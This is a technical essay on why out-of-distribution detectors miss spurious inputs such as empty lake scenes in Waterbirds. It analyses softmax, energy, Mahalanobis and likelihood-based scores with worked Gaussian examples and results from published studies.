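A spurious OOD input has some other content, $z_{\text{out}}$, where the core features would be. Ming and colleagues assume that $z_{\text{out}}$ is perpendicular to $\mu_{\text{inv}}$, so the content doesn't resemble one class of bird more than the other. The core term in the log-odds is then zero, and the classifier's probability for $y = 1$ is

$$P(y=1 \mid x) = \operatorname{sig}\!\left(2\beta\,p^\top z_e + \log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}\right), \qquad \operatorname{sig}(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

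Solving for the scene gives the theorem. For any probability $c$ between 0 and 1, the classifier outputs $c$ when

$$p^\top z_e = \frac{1}{2\beta}\log\frac{c\,(1-\eta)}{\eta\,(1-c)}.$$

In the example with $\eta = 0.5$ and $\beta = 2$, a typical water scene has $p^\top z_e = 2$. The log-odds are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, so the classifier labels the empty lake a waterbird with 99.97% confidence.

The classifier's confidence on a typical empty lake depends heavily on $\beta$. In the table, the variance is fixed at 1 and the classes are equally common.

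| $\beta$ | Accuracy using the scene alone | Typical $p^\top z_e$ | Log-odds of a typical empty lake | Confidence | Share of empty lakes with confidence of at least 0.9997 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97.7% | 2 | 8 | 0.9997 | 50% |
| 1 | 84.1% | 1 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.13% |
| 0.5 | 69.1% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 | practically none |

Halving $\beta$ divides the log-odds by four, because the weight and the typical scene value both halve. At $\beta = 1$, an unusually watery scene with $p^\top z_e = 2$ would still get a confidence of 0.98, but such scenes are less common.

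### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem proves that a high-confidence input exists for every row of the table. At $\beta = 2$, half of all empty lakes reach a confidence of 0.9997, while at $\beta = 0.5$ a lake would have to be 7.5 standard deviations more watery than average to reach it. So the theorem alone doesn't predict how often a detector will fail. Any linear classifier with some weight on an unbounded shortcut feature can reach arbitrarily high confidence in this way. The construction of $p$ adds a reason why comparing environments may leave that weight in place.

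The proof also assumes Gaussian features and a linear classifier, and it doesn't show that training a deep network will find the direction $p$. It doesn't address how far an input is from the training images in feature space either. An image of an empty lake could have log-odds of 8 and still be far from all of them, so a feature-based score might flag it.

The assumption about $z_{\text{out}}$ matters because a trained classifier keeps its weights on the core features, so a boat whose hull looks like a duck's body would still change the log-odds. Ming and colleagues remark that the result also holds if $z_{\text{out}}$ is random, as long as it is independent of the label and the environment. That is true of a probability calculated with knowledge of this independence, but not of the trained classifier's output.

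This helps explain a result that the theorem can't. When Ming and colleagues removed the correlation from Waterbirds ($r = 0.5$), about 60% of the empty scenes still passed the detector. Under the theorem, $\beta$ should be zero when there is no correlation, so the classifier should give every empty scene a probability of exactly 0.5 and the detector should flag it. The account $f(x) \approx g(z)$ doesn't explain the result either, because a classifier that used only the scene would be right half the time on these data, and theirs was right 96.9% of the time.

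Confidence may stay high because empty scenes don't have a core value of zero. The classifier never saw a training image without a bird, so training didn't fix its output for one. Suppose the core feature alone gives 96.9% accuracy in a one-dimensional Gaussian model, and empty scenes scatter around the decision boundary as widely as the birds of each class scatter around their own average. A detector that accepts 95% of the birds would then accept about 73% of the empty scenes, even without a shortcut. The model is too crude to read much into how close this is to 60%, but it shows that the miss rate can be high without a correlation.

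### Temperature and energy

Overconfidence has a standard remedy, temperature scaling, which divides all logits by a constant $T$ before applying the softmax. With two classes, the highest probability becomes

$$\operatorname{sig}\!\left(\frac{|f_1(x) - f_2(x)|}{T}\right).$$

For any positive temperature $T$, confidence rises with the gap between the logits. If an empty lake has a gap of 8 and a waterbird on land has a gap of 3.5, their confidences are 0.9997 and 0.97 at $T = 1$, and 0.88 and 0.71 at $T = 4$. The higher temperature lowers both confidences, but the lake still ranks above the bird. Once the threshold is reset to accept 95% of the ID inputs, the detector accepts the same images as before, so neither the AUROC nor the FPR95 changes.

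With three or more classes, temperature can change which of two images has the higher softmax confidence. An image with logits (10, 9, 0) has a confidence of 0.73 at $T = 1$ and 0.51 at $T = 5$, while one with logits (10, 8, 8) has 0.79 and 0.43. ODIN uses both a temperature and an input perturbation, but on two-class tasks such as Waterbirds and CelebA, only the perturbation can make it rank images differently from softmax confidence.

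The energy score looks more promising because it keeps the overall level of the logits. Let $a$ be the average of the two logits and $L$ the gap between them, which is also the log-odds. At $T = 1$, the negative energy is

$$-E(x) = a + \log\left(e^{L/2} + e^{-L/2}\right) \approx a + \frac{|L|}{2}$$

when the gap is large. The second part ranks images exactly as softmax confidence does, so energy can improve on it only if $a$ is higher for real birds than for empty scenes.

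Ordinary training doesn't push $a$ in that direction. The usual loss, cross-entropy, depends only on the softmax probabilities, which don't change when the same number is added to both logits. In the last layer, the updates for the two classes are equal and opposite, so the sum of the two weight vectors stays at its initial value, apart from any shrinkage by weight decay. The level can still vary between images because it depends on their features, but raising it for a bird never directly lowers the loss.

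Softmax confidence and energy perform almost identically in Zohrabi and colleagues' experiments with a pretrained ResNet-50. Softmax confidence has an AUROC of 62.3% on Waterbirds, 46.0% on CelebA and 38.5% on UrbanCars, while energy has 62.0%, 45.4% and 38.4%. Ming and colleagues found a larger difference on their version of CelebA, where softmax confidence reached 68.2% and energy 82.0%. The overall level of the logits must have carried useful information there, so the argument about training is a reason not to count on energy, but energy can still help.

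Zohrabi and colleagues also tested whether the softmax discards useful information. They compared the distance to the nearest reference point with a softmax over the negative distances, using the same features and reference points for both scores. The softmax score did substantially worse on the two-class datasets, but the gap was smaller on datasets with many classes. A softmax over two distances depends only on their difference, so an input at distances 2 and 10 gets the same confidence as one at 20 and 28, although the second is far from both classes.

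### Waterbirds on land score lower than empty lakes

Complete reliance on the shortcut wouldn't produce the AUROC of 38.5% on UrbanCars. If the output depended only on the scene, and the same scenes occurred with and without a car, both sets of images would have the same scores and the AUROC would be 50%. Something must also lower the scores of images with cars or raise the scores of those without.

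The example above shows how much conflicting cues can lower a score. A typical water scene adds 8 to the log-odds and a typical waterbird adds 4.5, so a waterbird on water has log-odds of 12.5 and an empty lake has 8. A waterbird on land has −8 + 4.5 = −3.5, so the classifier labels it a landbird with a confidence of 0.97. Its confidence on the empty lake is 0.9997, so a threshold between the two values flags the bird and accepts the lake.

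More generally, let the scene contribute $s$ and the bird $c$. The empty scene scores $s$ and the minority image scores $|s - c|$, which is lower whenever $c$ is less than $2s$. The classifier labels the minority image correctly when $c$ exceeds $s$, so if $c$ is between $s$ and $2s$, it gets the bird right but is less confident than it is about an empty lake. Zohrabi and colleagues show the same mechanism in a small artificial dataset, where a biased decision boundary gives the spurious OOD input high confidence and the minority ID input lower confidence.

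The size of the effect depends on the share of minority images in the ID test set. With the example's random variation included, a waterbird on water outscores an empty lake in 76% of pairs, but a waterbird on land does so in only 27%. If 5% of the ID images are minority images, as in training, the AUROC is 73% and the FPR95 is 88%. With the same classifier and lakes, raising that share to half lowers the AUROC to 51% and raises the FPR95 to 98%. The standard Waterbirds test set has this even split, and so does the validation set, according to *Just Train Twice* (2021).

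Two changes to the example could bring its AUROC well below 50%. First, an empty lake shows more water than a lake with a bird pasted over part of it. If the scene value of an empty lake averages 2.5 instead of 2, the AUROC falls to 41%. Second, the share of conflicting images could be larger. UrbanCars has two shortcuts, so if its test images were spread evenly over all combinations, three quarters of the cars would have at least one shortcut that goes with the other class. This fits the low AUROC on UrbanCars, though Zohrabi and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

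However, minority images don't always score low. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, studied classifiers that decline to answer when their confidence is below a threshold. For two classes, they measured confidence as half the log-odds, with a negative sign when the prediction was wrong. Across five datasets, the group with the lowest accuracy had a disproportionate number of confident but wrong predictions. One would expect such errors when the shortcut far outweighs the core feature. A waterbird on land would then pass the detector but be labeled "landbird".

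On CelebA, a ResNet-50 labelled fewer than half of the worst group correctly, and Jones and colleagues found that raising the threshold lowered accuracy on the remaining images. On Waterbirds, the network labelled more than half of the worst group correctly, so the example above overstates the shortcut's strength there. Raising the threshold on Waterbirds sometimes increased accuracy and sometimes lowered it. An engineer who raises the threshold to reject more empty lakes may therefore also reject minority birds that the classifier labels correctly, while keeping some that it mislabels.

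### Uncertainty about the label

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that detectors go wrong by treating doubt about the label as evidence that the input is unfamiliar. Such detectors can flag an ordinary input because the classifier is unsure which class it fits, and miss an input that fits none of the classes because the classifier is confident. The paper gives the example of a cat-and-dog classifier that confidently labels an airplane because it happens to have a feature that separates cats from dogs.

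They found both errors on ImageNet without planting a shortcut. Some ImageNet photographs contain objects from several classes, so more than one label is correct. Classifiers were less certain about these than about other ID photographs, and output-based scores separated them from the unknown objects in ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 60%. The scores also failed to detect some OOD inputs, performing near chance at telling pictures of striped textures from ImageNet photographs. Across 14 models, the average FPR95 of softmax confidence, energy and two similar scores was above 60%.

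One common way to estimate a classifier's uncertainty is to train an ensemble of classifiers and treat disagreement between them as a warning. Li and colleagues argue that this is not enough, because the disagreement reflects a shortage of training data and so shrinks as the data grow, while the unfamiliar inputs remain. They tested this with a classifier for airplanes, dogs and trucks, using an approximate distribution over its last-layer weights instead of a single set. With more training data, the distribution narrowed and detection got worse, approaching the performance of a classifier with a single set of weights.

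The objection applies to the empty lake. The probability of 0.9997 in Ming and colleagues' model is exactly what a classifier that knew the training distribution perfectly would give, so more photographs with the same correlation wouldn't lower it. Classifiers trained on those photographs could all learn the same shortcut and agree about the lake. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) describes a similar problem in language models, where misleading associations in the training text produce confident, consistent false statements that standard hallucination detectors miss.

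## Why do distance and density scores inherit the shortcut?

Distance scores can inherit the shortcut even though they don't use the classifier's last layer, whose weights favour the scene. The encoder may discard everything about the bird, so that an empty lake and a duck on a lake produce the same features. Or the features may describe the bird well, but in only a few dimensions, while the empty lake looks normal in hundreds of others.

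No score can recover information that the encoder has discarded. If the information is still there, a better score might find it.

### When the features leave out the bird

If an encoder records only the scene, then birds and empty scenes with the same proportions of water and land have the same distribution of feature vectors $\varphi(x)$. Any score computed from $\varphi(x)$ therefore has the same distribution on both sets. A threshold that accepts 95% of the birds also accepts 95% of the empty scenes, and the AUROC is 50%. This holds for the Mahalanobis distance, nearest-neighbour scores and even the exact density of $\varphi(x)$.

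Partial overlap sets a weaker limit. Let $P$ and $Q$ be the feature distributions of ID and OOD inputs, and let $\delta$ be the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of feature vectors. If the detector accepts the set $A$, then

$$\text{FPR95} = Q(A) \;\geq\; P(A) - \delta = 0.95 - \delta.$$

If $\delta = 0.3$, for example, every possible score misses at least 65% of the OOD inputs.

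In a small experiment, Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on three classes of CIFAR-10 (airplanes, cats and trucks), and it reached 95% accuracy. When they tested it on dogs, the dogs' features almost entirely overlapped with those of the cats, and the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 53.7%. A network can distinguish cats from vehicles without any feature that distinguishes cats from dogs, so training didn't require it to learn one. Dogs share much more with cats than a background, so they aren't spurious OOD inputs, but the same argument applies to any feature that doesn't help predict the ID labels.

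A shortcut could make bird features unnecessary in the same way, but Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) found in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* that encoders often retain the core features. They trained classifiers in the ordinary way on data with a shortcut, froze the encoder, and fitted a new last layer on data in which the shortcut no longer predicted the label. This matched or beat more elaborate methods on the standard shortcut benchmarks. A new last layer can only reweight features that the encoder already computes, so the encoder must still have computed the core features after the original training.

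This evidence shows that features separating waterbirds from landbirds survive, but a novelty detector needs features that separate a bird from no bird to flag an empty lake, and training on the ID labels doesn't directly reward those. An encoder that measured only how duck-like the shapes in an image were might give the same value to an empty forest and a forest with a sparrow.

Li and colleagues tried to measure how much information is missing in larger models. For four networks trained on ImageNet, they fitted a linear classifier to separate the features of ID and OOD images, using labelled examples of both. No real detector has such examples, so they treat this "oracle" as a stand-in for the best possible feature-based score, and its errors as irreducible. The oracle couldn't cleanly separate ID images from those in ImageNet-OOD, which shows unknown objects in familiar-looking pictures.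 The error fell only slowly with scale and was still above 5% for the largest model they tested, a vision transformer pretrained on internet-scale data.

"Irreducible" is too strong a word for this error, because the oracle is linear and the Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores are not. If the OOD features sat in the middle of a ring of ID features, a nearest-neighbour score would separate the two but a linear classifier would not. The measured error is therefore a rough estimate of how much information is missing, and could overstate it.

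### When the scene outnumbers the bird

Now suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the encoder keeps every feature and there is only one class. The features of an ID input are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. An OOD input follows the same distribution in every dimension except one core dimension, where its mean is 3, a large shift of three standard deviations.

Here, the squared Mahalanobis distance is the sum of the squared features. With only the core dimension, the threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs is a distance of 1.96, and the detector flags 85% of the OOD inputs.

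A ResNet-18 has 512 features, so the squared distance of an ID input averages 512, with a standard deviation of 32, and the threshold rises to about 566. The core shift adds only 9 to the average, so OOD inputs average 521, well below the threshold. The detector flags about 9% of them, only slightly more than the 5% of ID inputs it flags by mistake.

| Dimensions in total | Dimensions that match the ID data | Share of OOD inputs flagged |
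|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 85% |
| 10 | 9 | 49% |
| 100 | 99 | 16% |
| 512 | 511 | 9% |
| 2,048 | 2,047 | 7% |

With 512 dimensions, the core shift would have to be about 9.6 standard deviations for the detector to flag 85% again. Detection also improves when more dimensions differ. A shift of three standard deviations in each of ten core dimensions adds 90 to the squared distance, and the detector then flags about 83%.

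Zhang and Ranganath make a similar argument without the numbers. They argue that features contain information about the scene however strong or weak the correlation is, which makes spurious OOD inputs resemble ID inputs along more of the directions in which the data vary. That would explain why their Mahalanobis results were poor but fairly stable as the correlation changed. For the same reason, they add a penalty during training to remove the scene from the features.

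### Between the two classes

The example makes the OOD input easier to detect by moving it away from all of the ID data. An empty lake may instead land between the two classes. In the Gaussian model from the previous section, the core feature averages 1.5 for waterbirds, −1.5 for landbirds and 0 for inputs with no bird, so the average input with no bird is only 1.5 standard deviations from either class mean.

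Even with no scene dimensions, the Mahalanobis score fails on such an input. It measures the distance to the nearest class mean, so a threshold that accepts 95% of the birds flags only core values beyond about ±3.1. If empty lakes vary around 0 as much as each class varies around its own mean, the detector flags 0.2% of them, compared with 5% of birds. In a plot of real features from Ming and colleagues' CelebA experiment, the bald men similarly fell between the clusters for grey and non-grey hair and partly overlapped with them, while images of house numbers formed a separate cluster.

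The correlation also enters the Mahalanobis score through the covariance matrix. Say that one feature equals 1 for a water scene and −1 for a land scene. A share $r$ of the waterbirds are on water, so the waterbirds' average for this feature is $2r-1$ and its variance within the class is $4r(1-r)$. The feature then contributes to a waterbird's squared distance from its own class mean by

$$\frac{(2r)^2}{4r(1-r)} = \frac{r}{1-r} \ \text{ on land}, \qquad \frac{(2(1-r))^2}{4r(1-r)} = \frac{1-r}{r} \ \text{ on water}.$$

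Without a correlation, the penalty for a waterbird is 1 both on land and on water. At $r = 0.95$, as in the original Waterbirds data, it is 19 on land and 0.05 on water. An empty lake also gets a penalty of only 0.05.

With the same core values as before, a typical empty lake at $r = 0.95$ has a squared distance of 2.3, of which 2.25 comes from the core feature and 0.05 from the scene. A typical waterbird on land has a squared distance of 19 from the waterbird mean and about 9 from the landbird mean, and its score uses the smaller value. The detector therefore scores the empty lake as more familiar than the waterbird on land. At $r = 0.5$ the order is reversed, because the lake's squared distance is 3.25 and the bird's is 1.

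So a distance score can penalise minority birds much as softmax confidence does, even though it doesn't use the classifier's last layer. The example also suggests that the effect may be weak in practice, because a difference of 7 between the lake and the bird is large with only two features but small next to the random variation of about 32 that 512 independent features produce.

### Exact densities

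Zhang and Ranganath argue that if the features contain all the information needed to tell ID from OOD inputs, a detector using the exact density of the ID features would succeed, even if the features also described the scene. They attribute the failures to estimation error, which harms detection more when few dimensions carry the relevant difference.

The example with 512 dimensions, however, has no estimation error. The ID log-density is a constant minus half the squared Mahalanobis distance, so the Mahalanobis score ranks inputs exactly as the true density does. It still flags only 9% of the OOD inputs, although the core dimension contains enough information to flag 85%.

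The claim is right if OOD inputs fall where the ID density is zero or extremely low. If no ID input ever had a core value above 2, an input with a core value of 3 would have an ID density of zero, and a detector using the exact density would flag it however many scene features matched. Zhang and Ranganath seem to have this case in mind, since they describe the core features of the two kinds of input as non-overlapping. If the distributions overlap, knowing the exact ID density isn't enough.

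Li and colleagues give the underlying reason, which is that a density answers the wrong question. The odds that an input is OOD depend on the ratio

$$\frac{p(x \mid \text{OOD})}{p(x \mid \text{ID})},$$

and the denominator alone says nothing about the ratio. In the example, the 511 matching dimensions cancel and the ratio depends only on the core feature. A detector that used it would flag 91% of the OOD inputs. But computing the ratio requires knowing what the OOD inputs look like.

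They also show that a worse density model can be a better detector. In one example, ID inputs follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and OOD inputs a Gaussian with mean 2, both with variance 1. The correct ID model ranks inputs by their distance from 0 and has an AUROC of 85.5%. A model that wrongly puts the ID mean at a huge negative number ranks inputs by how far left they are and reaches 92.1%. It does better because its mean happens to be misplaced in the direction away from the OOD inputs.

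The same thing happened with real features. Li and colleagues fitted the Gaussian model behind the Mahalanobis score to ImageNet features from a ResNet-50, then gradually replaced its covariance matrix with the identity matrix. As they did, the model fit the in-distribution data increasingly poorly, but its AUROC on ImageNet-OOD rose steadily.

### Choosing which features to ignore

Removing irrelevant dimensions should help if they drown out the relevant ones, and Li and colleagues tested how much it could help. They ran a principal component analysis on ID and OOD features together, then computed the Mahalanobis score from only the leading 32, 64, 128 or 256 components, whichever gave the best result. Across four ImageNet models, the AUROC rose by more than 10 points on average. For the two vision transformers, this closed nearly all of the gap between the Mahalanobis score and the oracle.

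However, the selection used the OOD images. With one of the transformers, the 32 components computed from ImageNet and ImageNet-OOD improved detection of ImageNet-OOD but made it much worse on textures and on photographs of plants and animals. Tuning the features to detect empty lakes might therefore make a detector worse at detecting other OOD inputs.

Relative Mahalanobis distance tries to find the irrelevant directions from ID data alone. It fits one extra Gaussian to all the training features, ignoring the classes, and subtracts the squared distance $d_0^2$ under that Gaussian from the squared distance $d_k^2$ to each class:

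$$S_{\text{rel}}(x) = -\min_k \left[\, d_k(x)^2 - d_0(x)^2 \,\right].$$

The total covariance of the features is the within-class covariance plus the covariance of the class means. After the features are rescaled so that the within-class covariance is the identity, the two distances agree in every direction in which the class means don't differ, so those directions cancel when one distance is subtracted from the other. This is useful if those directions contain only noise.

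With two classes, though, the means differ in just one direction, so the score depends only on where an input falls along the line through them. Like the logit of a linear classifier, it varies along a single direction. Everything else cancels, including any feature that both kinds of bird have and an empty lake lacks.

The results of Zohrabi and colleagues fit this account. Switching from the ordinary to the relative Mahalanobis score lowered the AUROC on their three two-class datasets, from 90.2% to 59.4% on Waterbirds, from 91.8% to 47.4% on UrbanCars and from 57.8% to 33.6% on CelebA. It raised the AUROC from 62.9% to 81.9% on the animal photographs, which have 24 known classes, and from 58.4% to 68.8% on Spurious ImageNet, which has 100 classes. They didn't test the explanation, and the datasets differ in more than the number of classes. On ImageNet itself, Li and colleagues found that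 the relative score improved results for vision transformers little or not at all.

### Why papers disagree about the Mahalanobis score

Published AUROCs for the Mahalanobis score on empty Waterbirds scenes range from 74% to 90%, and papers differ on whether it beats softmax confidence. Comparing the two scores within each paper helps, because both are evaluated on the same images.

| Paper | Encoder | Features used | Mahalanobis AUROC | Softmax confidence AUROC |
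|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zohrabi and colleagues | ResNet-50, pretrained | last layer before the output | 90.2% | 62.3% |
| *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data* | ResNet-18, fine-tuned | several layers | 84.7% | 77.2% |
| Ming and colleagues | ResNet-18, fine-tuned | all layers | 82.7% | 79.2% |
| *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data* | ResNet-18, fine-tuned | last layer before the output | 73.8% | 77.2% |

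(*Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data* lists two versions of the score, MDS and MDSEns. It follows the OpenOOD toolkit, in which MDS uses the last layer and MDSEns combines several.)

The Mahalanobis score performs worse than softmax confidence only when it uses the last layer of a fine-tuned network. Zhang and Ranganath's poor Waterbirds results also came from the last layer of a trained ResNet-18, so they don't really conflict with Ming and colleagues' results.

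The pattern could arise because fine-tuning discards useful features. Fine-tuning favors last-layer features that help separate waterbirds from landbirds, and detecting whether a bird is present doesn't help with that. Earlier layers respond to edges and textures whether or not they predict the label, so they may still register that a bird's outline is missing. The last layer of a pretrained encoder probably keeps such features too, because the encoder had to distinguish many kinds of object. Zohrabi and colleagues did find that fine-tuning on Waterbirds generally made detection worse, especially for feature-based scores.

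Other differences between the studies complicate the comparison. Ming and colleagues used a correlation strength of 0.7 and Zohrabi and colleagues used 0.9, and their copies of Waterbirds and their networks also differ. Using more layers does not always help. On CelebA, *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data* reports an AUROC of 59.4% for the single-layer score and 56.4% for the multi-layer score, against 82.5% for softmax confidence. On their version of CelebA, Ming and colleagues found that the Mahalanobis score over all layers did better than softmax confidence, with 83.1% against 68.2%.

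In *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data*, the single-layer score has an AUROC of 73.8% on Waterbirds but an FPR95 of 93.6%, close to the 95% expected from features with no information. The lowest-scoring 5% of the birds score below nearly all of the empty scenes, so a threshold that accepts most of those birds also accepts nearly all of the scenes. Minority birds would produce these low scores if the covariance matrix penalised them as in the example above, but the paper doesn't break the scores down by group.

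### Red ink and black ink

The Mahalanobis score gives little weight to high-variance directions. This is sensible if those directions describe the scene, since a duck shouldn't be flagged just because the lake is unusual, but it makes the score less sensitive to novelty that appears in those directions.

In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to label skin lesions as malignant or benign, using only photographs without rulers, ink marks or colour charts. They tested whether detectors would flag photographs with ink on the skin. The Mahalanobis score had a 31.5% higher AUROC for red ink than for black, although one might expect red ink to be harder to detect because the lesions are reddish.

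The name refers to a psychology experiment in which people counted basketball passes between players in white shirts, and many failed to notice a person in a black gorilla suit walking through the scene. Later studies found that people more often notice unexpected objects that resemble what they are watching for. Anthony and colleagues argue that novelty detectors have a similar bias and more easily detect unfamiliar marks that look like the part of the image the classifier relies on.

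The effect was widespread among the 40 detectors tested. The study labelled the marks in 11,355 images by colour and averaged results over 25 random seeds. On the real skin images, feature-based scores lost an average of 7.1 AUROC points when the marks differed in colour from the lesions, while confidence-based scores lost 1.5. The photographs with black charts might have been harder for some other reason, so the study also recoloured the charts digitally and left the rest of the image unchanged. Most detectors still did worse on the dissimilar colours.

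The missed marks also lowered diagnostic classification accuracy by 20 points on images with purple ink and by 9 points on images with black ink.

Anthony and colleagues attribute the large drop for feature-based scores to the variance of the features. They split the features of the training images into principal components and measured how well each one separated similar from dissimilar marks. Components with higher variance tended to separate them better (rank correlation 0.47). A change from red to black ink therefore moves the features a long way, but mostly in directions that the Mahalanobis score weights lightly.

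They then removed the five components most sensitive to chart colour. This narrowed the gap between ink colours for several feature-based scores, even though they had chosen the components using charts rather than ink. Random colour changes during training were less reliable, helping some scores but widening the gap for others. Removing components still requires example images with foreign marks, which is a milder version of the problem that Li and colleagues describe.

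A second experiment changed the brightness of the heart in chest X-rays. The heart normally appears bright, and a classifier for enlarged hearts should rely on that area. The researchers added squares covering 1% of the image, and the Mahalanobis score detected bright squares better than dark ones, by 6.3 AUROC points on average. When they darkened the hearts in the training images and retrained the classifier, the score detected dark squares better, by 4.3 points.

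This reversal fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, because darkening the hearts changes the statistics of the training images as well as the features the classifier uses. Detectors that don't use the classifier also lost 6.8 points on average for dissimilar colours, though results varied widely between detectors. The features the classifier uses can't explain those losses, so at least part of the effect may come from the images themselves.

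Most of these inputs are also not OOD in the way an empty lake is. A photograph with ink still shows a lesion, with ink added to an otherwise familiar image. The boat on the lake is a closer parallel. If the effect carries over, a detector trained on birds might more easily detect a boat with a bird's colours, but none of these studies tested that.

### Density models of the whole image

Another approach replaces the classifier with a generative model trained on the ID images to estimate the probability of each picture. Training uses no labels, so the model can't learn that water predicts waterbirds. Backgrounds cause a different problem here because they make up most of the picture.

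Many such models predict one pixel at a time from the pixels before it, so the log-likelihood is a sum:

$$\log p(x) = \sum_i \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}).$$

Suppose a picture has 10,000 pixels, of which 1,000 show a duck and the rest show water. If each water pixel adds −2 to the density score and each duck pixel adds −3, the total is −21,000. A boat is less familiar than a duck, so suppose each of its pixels adds −4. Replacing the duck with a boat of the same size lowers the total only to −22,000. An empty lake scores −20,000, which makes it appear more likely than the duck picture, because water is easier to predict than a duck.

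The water can also mask the boat's effect on the total. On a calm lake, where each water pixel contributes −1.5 instead of −2, the total for the boat picture rises by 4,500, more than four times the difference between a boat and a duck.

Real models show related failures. Normalising flows compute an exact likelihood by turning an image into noise in reversible steps. Li and colleagues cite earlier findings that these flows respond more to correlations between nearby pixels than to the objects shown. They also trained flows of several sizes on CelebA faces and used them to detect CIFAR-10 images. Beyond a certain point, the flows that gave the faces a higher likelihood were worse detectors.

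They add that a likelihood depends on details that may have nothing to do with novelty. In their example, the ID data contain a thousand breeds of dog and ten breeds of cat. A model that learns the frequency of every breed would typically rate a dog as a hundred times less likely than a cat because the dogs are divided into more breeds. Someone who wants to detect other animals would need a model that ignores breeds, and choosing what to ignore again requires an idea of what counts as OOD.

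### Cancelling the background

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, proposed subtracting the background's contribution. They treat an input as a background part $x_B$ and a semantic part $x_S$, and assume that the two are independent, so that $p(x) = p(x_B)\,p(x_S)$. They train one model $p_\theta$ on the ID data and a second model $p_{\theta_0}$ on corrupted copies, in which random values replace some of the pixels. The corruption is meant to destroy the structure of the objects but leave the general statistics of the background. If both models predict the background equally well, it cancels:

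$$\text{LLR}(x) = \log \frac{p_\theta(x)}{p_{\theta_0}(x)} \approx \log \frac{p_\theta(x_S)}{p_{\theta_0}(x_S)}.$$

In the invented example, the background model also gives each water pixel −2, but it gives each pixel of a duck or a boat −4 because it has learned neither. The duck picture scores −21,000 + 22,000 = 1,000. The boat picture and the empty lake both score 0, so a threshold between 0 and 1,000 flags both, whether the lake is calm or rough.

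A shortcut violates the independence assumption because the kind of bird depends on the scene, but this has little effect on the log-likelihood. In the Waterbirds training set, 85% of the birds on water are waterbirds, compared with 1.6% of the birds on land. A model that learned these frequencies would lower the log-likelihood of a waterbird on land by about 4, whereas a bird contributes 1,000.

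The cancellation is more fragile. Suppose the main model predicts water slightly better than the background model does, by 0.1 per pixel. An empty lake then scores 1,000 instead of 0, as much as the duck scored when the cancellation was perfect. If the advantage were constant, the duck's score would also rise, to 1,900, and the duck would still score higher than the lake. But if the advantage is 0.1 for some scenes and zero for others, an empty lake with the advantage scores as high as a duck in a scene without it. To prevent this, the corrupted copies have to preserve the background almost perfectly while still destroying the bird.

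*Projection Regret* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2023) applies the same idea of subtraction to diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. The method adds noise to a test image, then uses a diffusion model trained on ID data to remove it. The result, $\Pi(x)$, tends to be an ID image with a similar background. For example, a boat on a lake might become a duck on much the same lake.

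One could use the perceptual distance $d$ between the original and this projection as a novelty score, but small changes in a complicated background can outweigh the change from boat to duck. So they project a second time to estimate how much the background alone contributes. Leaving out the noise levels and the averaging over random draws, the score is

$$d\big(x, \Pi(x)\big) - d\big(\Pi(x), \Pi(\Pi(x))\big),$$

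with higher values for less familiar inputs. The first projection already shows an ID image, so projecting it again should change the background by about as much as before but leave the duck a duck.

This works for an empty lake only if the model adds a bird. If it returns another empty lake, both distances measure only the water, so the score is close to zero and the lake passes as familiar. A diffusion model can reproduce content that should count as novel. Li and colleagues added noise to close-up pictures of textures and had a diffusion model trained on ImageNet restore them. The model often restored them accurately, although it had never trained on those pictures, and a novelty score based on its ordinary training loss did badly at detecting them.

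## Does training the classifier to ignore the shortcut repair the detector?

Training the classifier to ignore the shortcut improves the detector but doesn't repair it. In the best-documented test, on Waterbirds at r = 0.7, this training raised the AUROC on empty scenes from 82.1% to 86.9%. The method also requires knowing what the shortcut is and having training images in which it appears with a class it doesn't usually accompany.

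Zhang and Ranganath's version, nuisance-aware detection, keeps the existing novelty scores and changes only how the classifier learns. For output-based scores, they reweight the training images. For feature-based scores, they also add a penalty that reduces how much information the features carry about the scene.

### Reweighting the training images

Let $y$ be the label of a training image and $z$ its shortcut feature, here the scene. Reweighting multiplies the image's loss by

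$$w(y,z) = \frac{p(y)}{p(y \mid z)}.$$

Suppose that waterbirds and landbirds are equally common, so $p(y)$ is 0.5 for every image, and that r = 0.9. A waterbird on water has $p(y \mid z) = 0.9$ and a weight of 0.56, while a waterbird on land has $p(y \mid z) = 0.1$ and a weight of 5. Each majority group makes up 45% of the images and each minority group 5%, so after weighting, every group contributes 25% of the total and the scene no longer predicts the type of bird.

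The weights come from nuisance-randomized distillation (NURD), a classification method that Puli, Zhang and colleagues developed in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations* (2021). The training distribution factors as $p(x \mid y,z)\,p(y \mid z)\,p(z)$. Multiplying by the weight replaces $p(y \mid z)$ with $p(y)$ and leaves the other two factors unchanged. The weighted data therefore behave as if someone had photographed both kinds of bird in front of randomly chosen scenes.

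The weighted groups are equal in size only if the classes and scenes were balanced to begin with. With the group sizes of the original Waterbirds training set, the 56 waterbirds on land get a weight of 14.7 each and the 1,057 waterbirds on water get 0.27 each. Waterbirds then make up 23% of the weighted images in each scene, which removes the correlation between bird and scene, but landbirds are still the majority. Zhang and Ranganath correct for this class imbalance as well.

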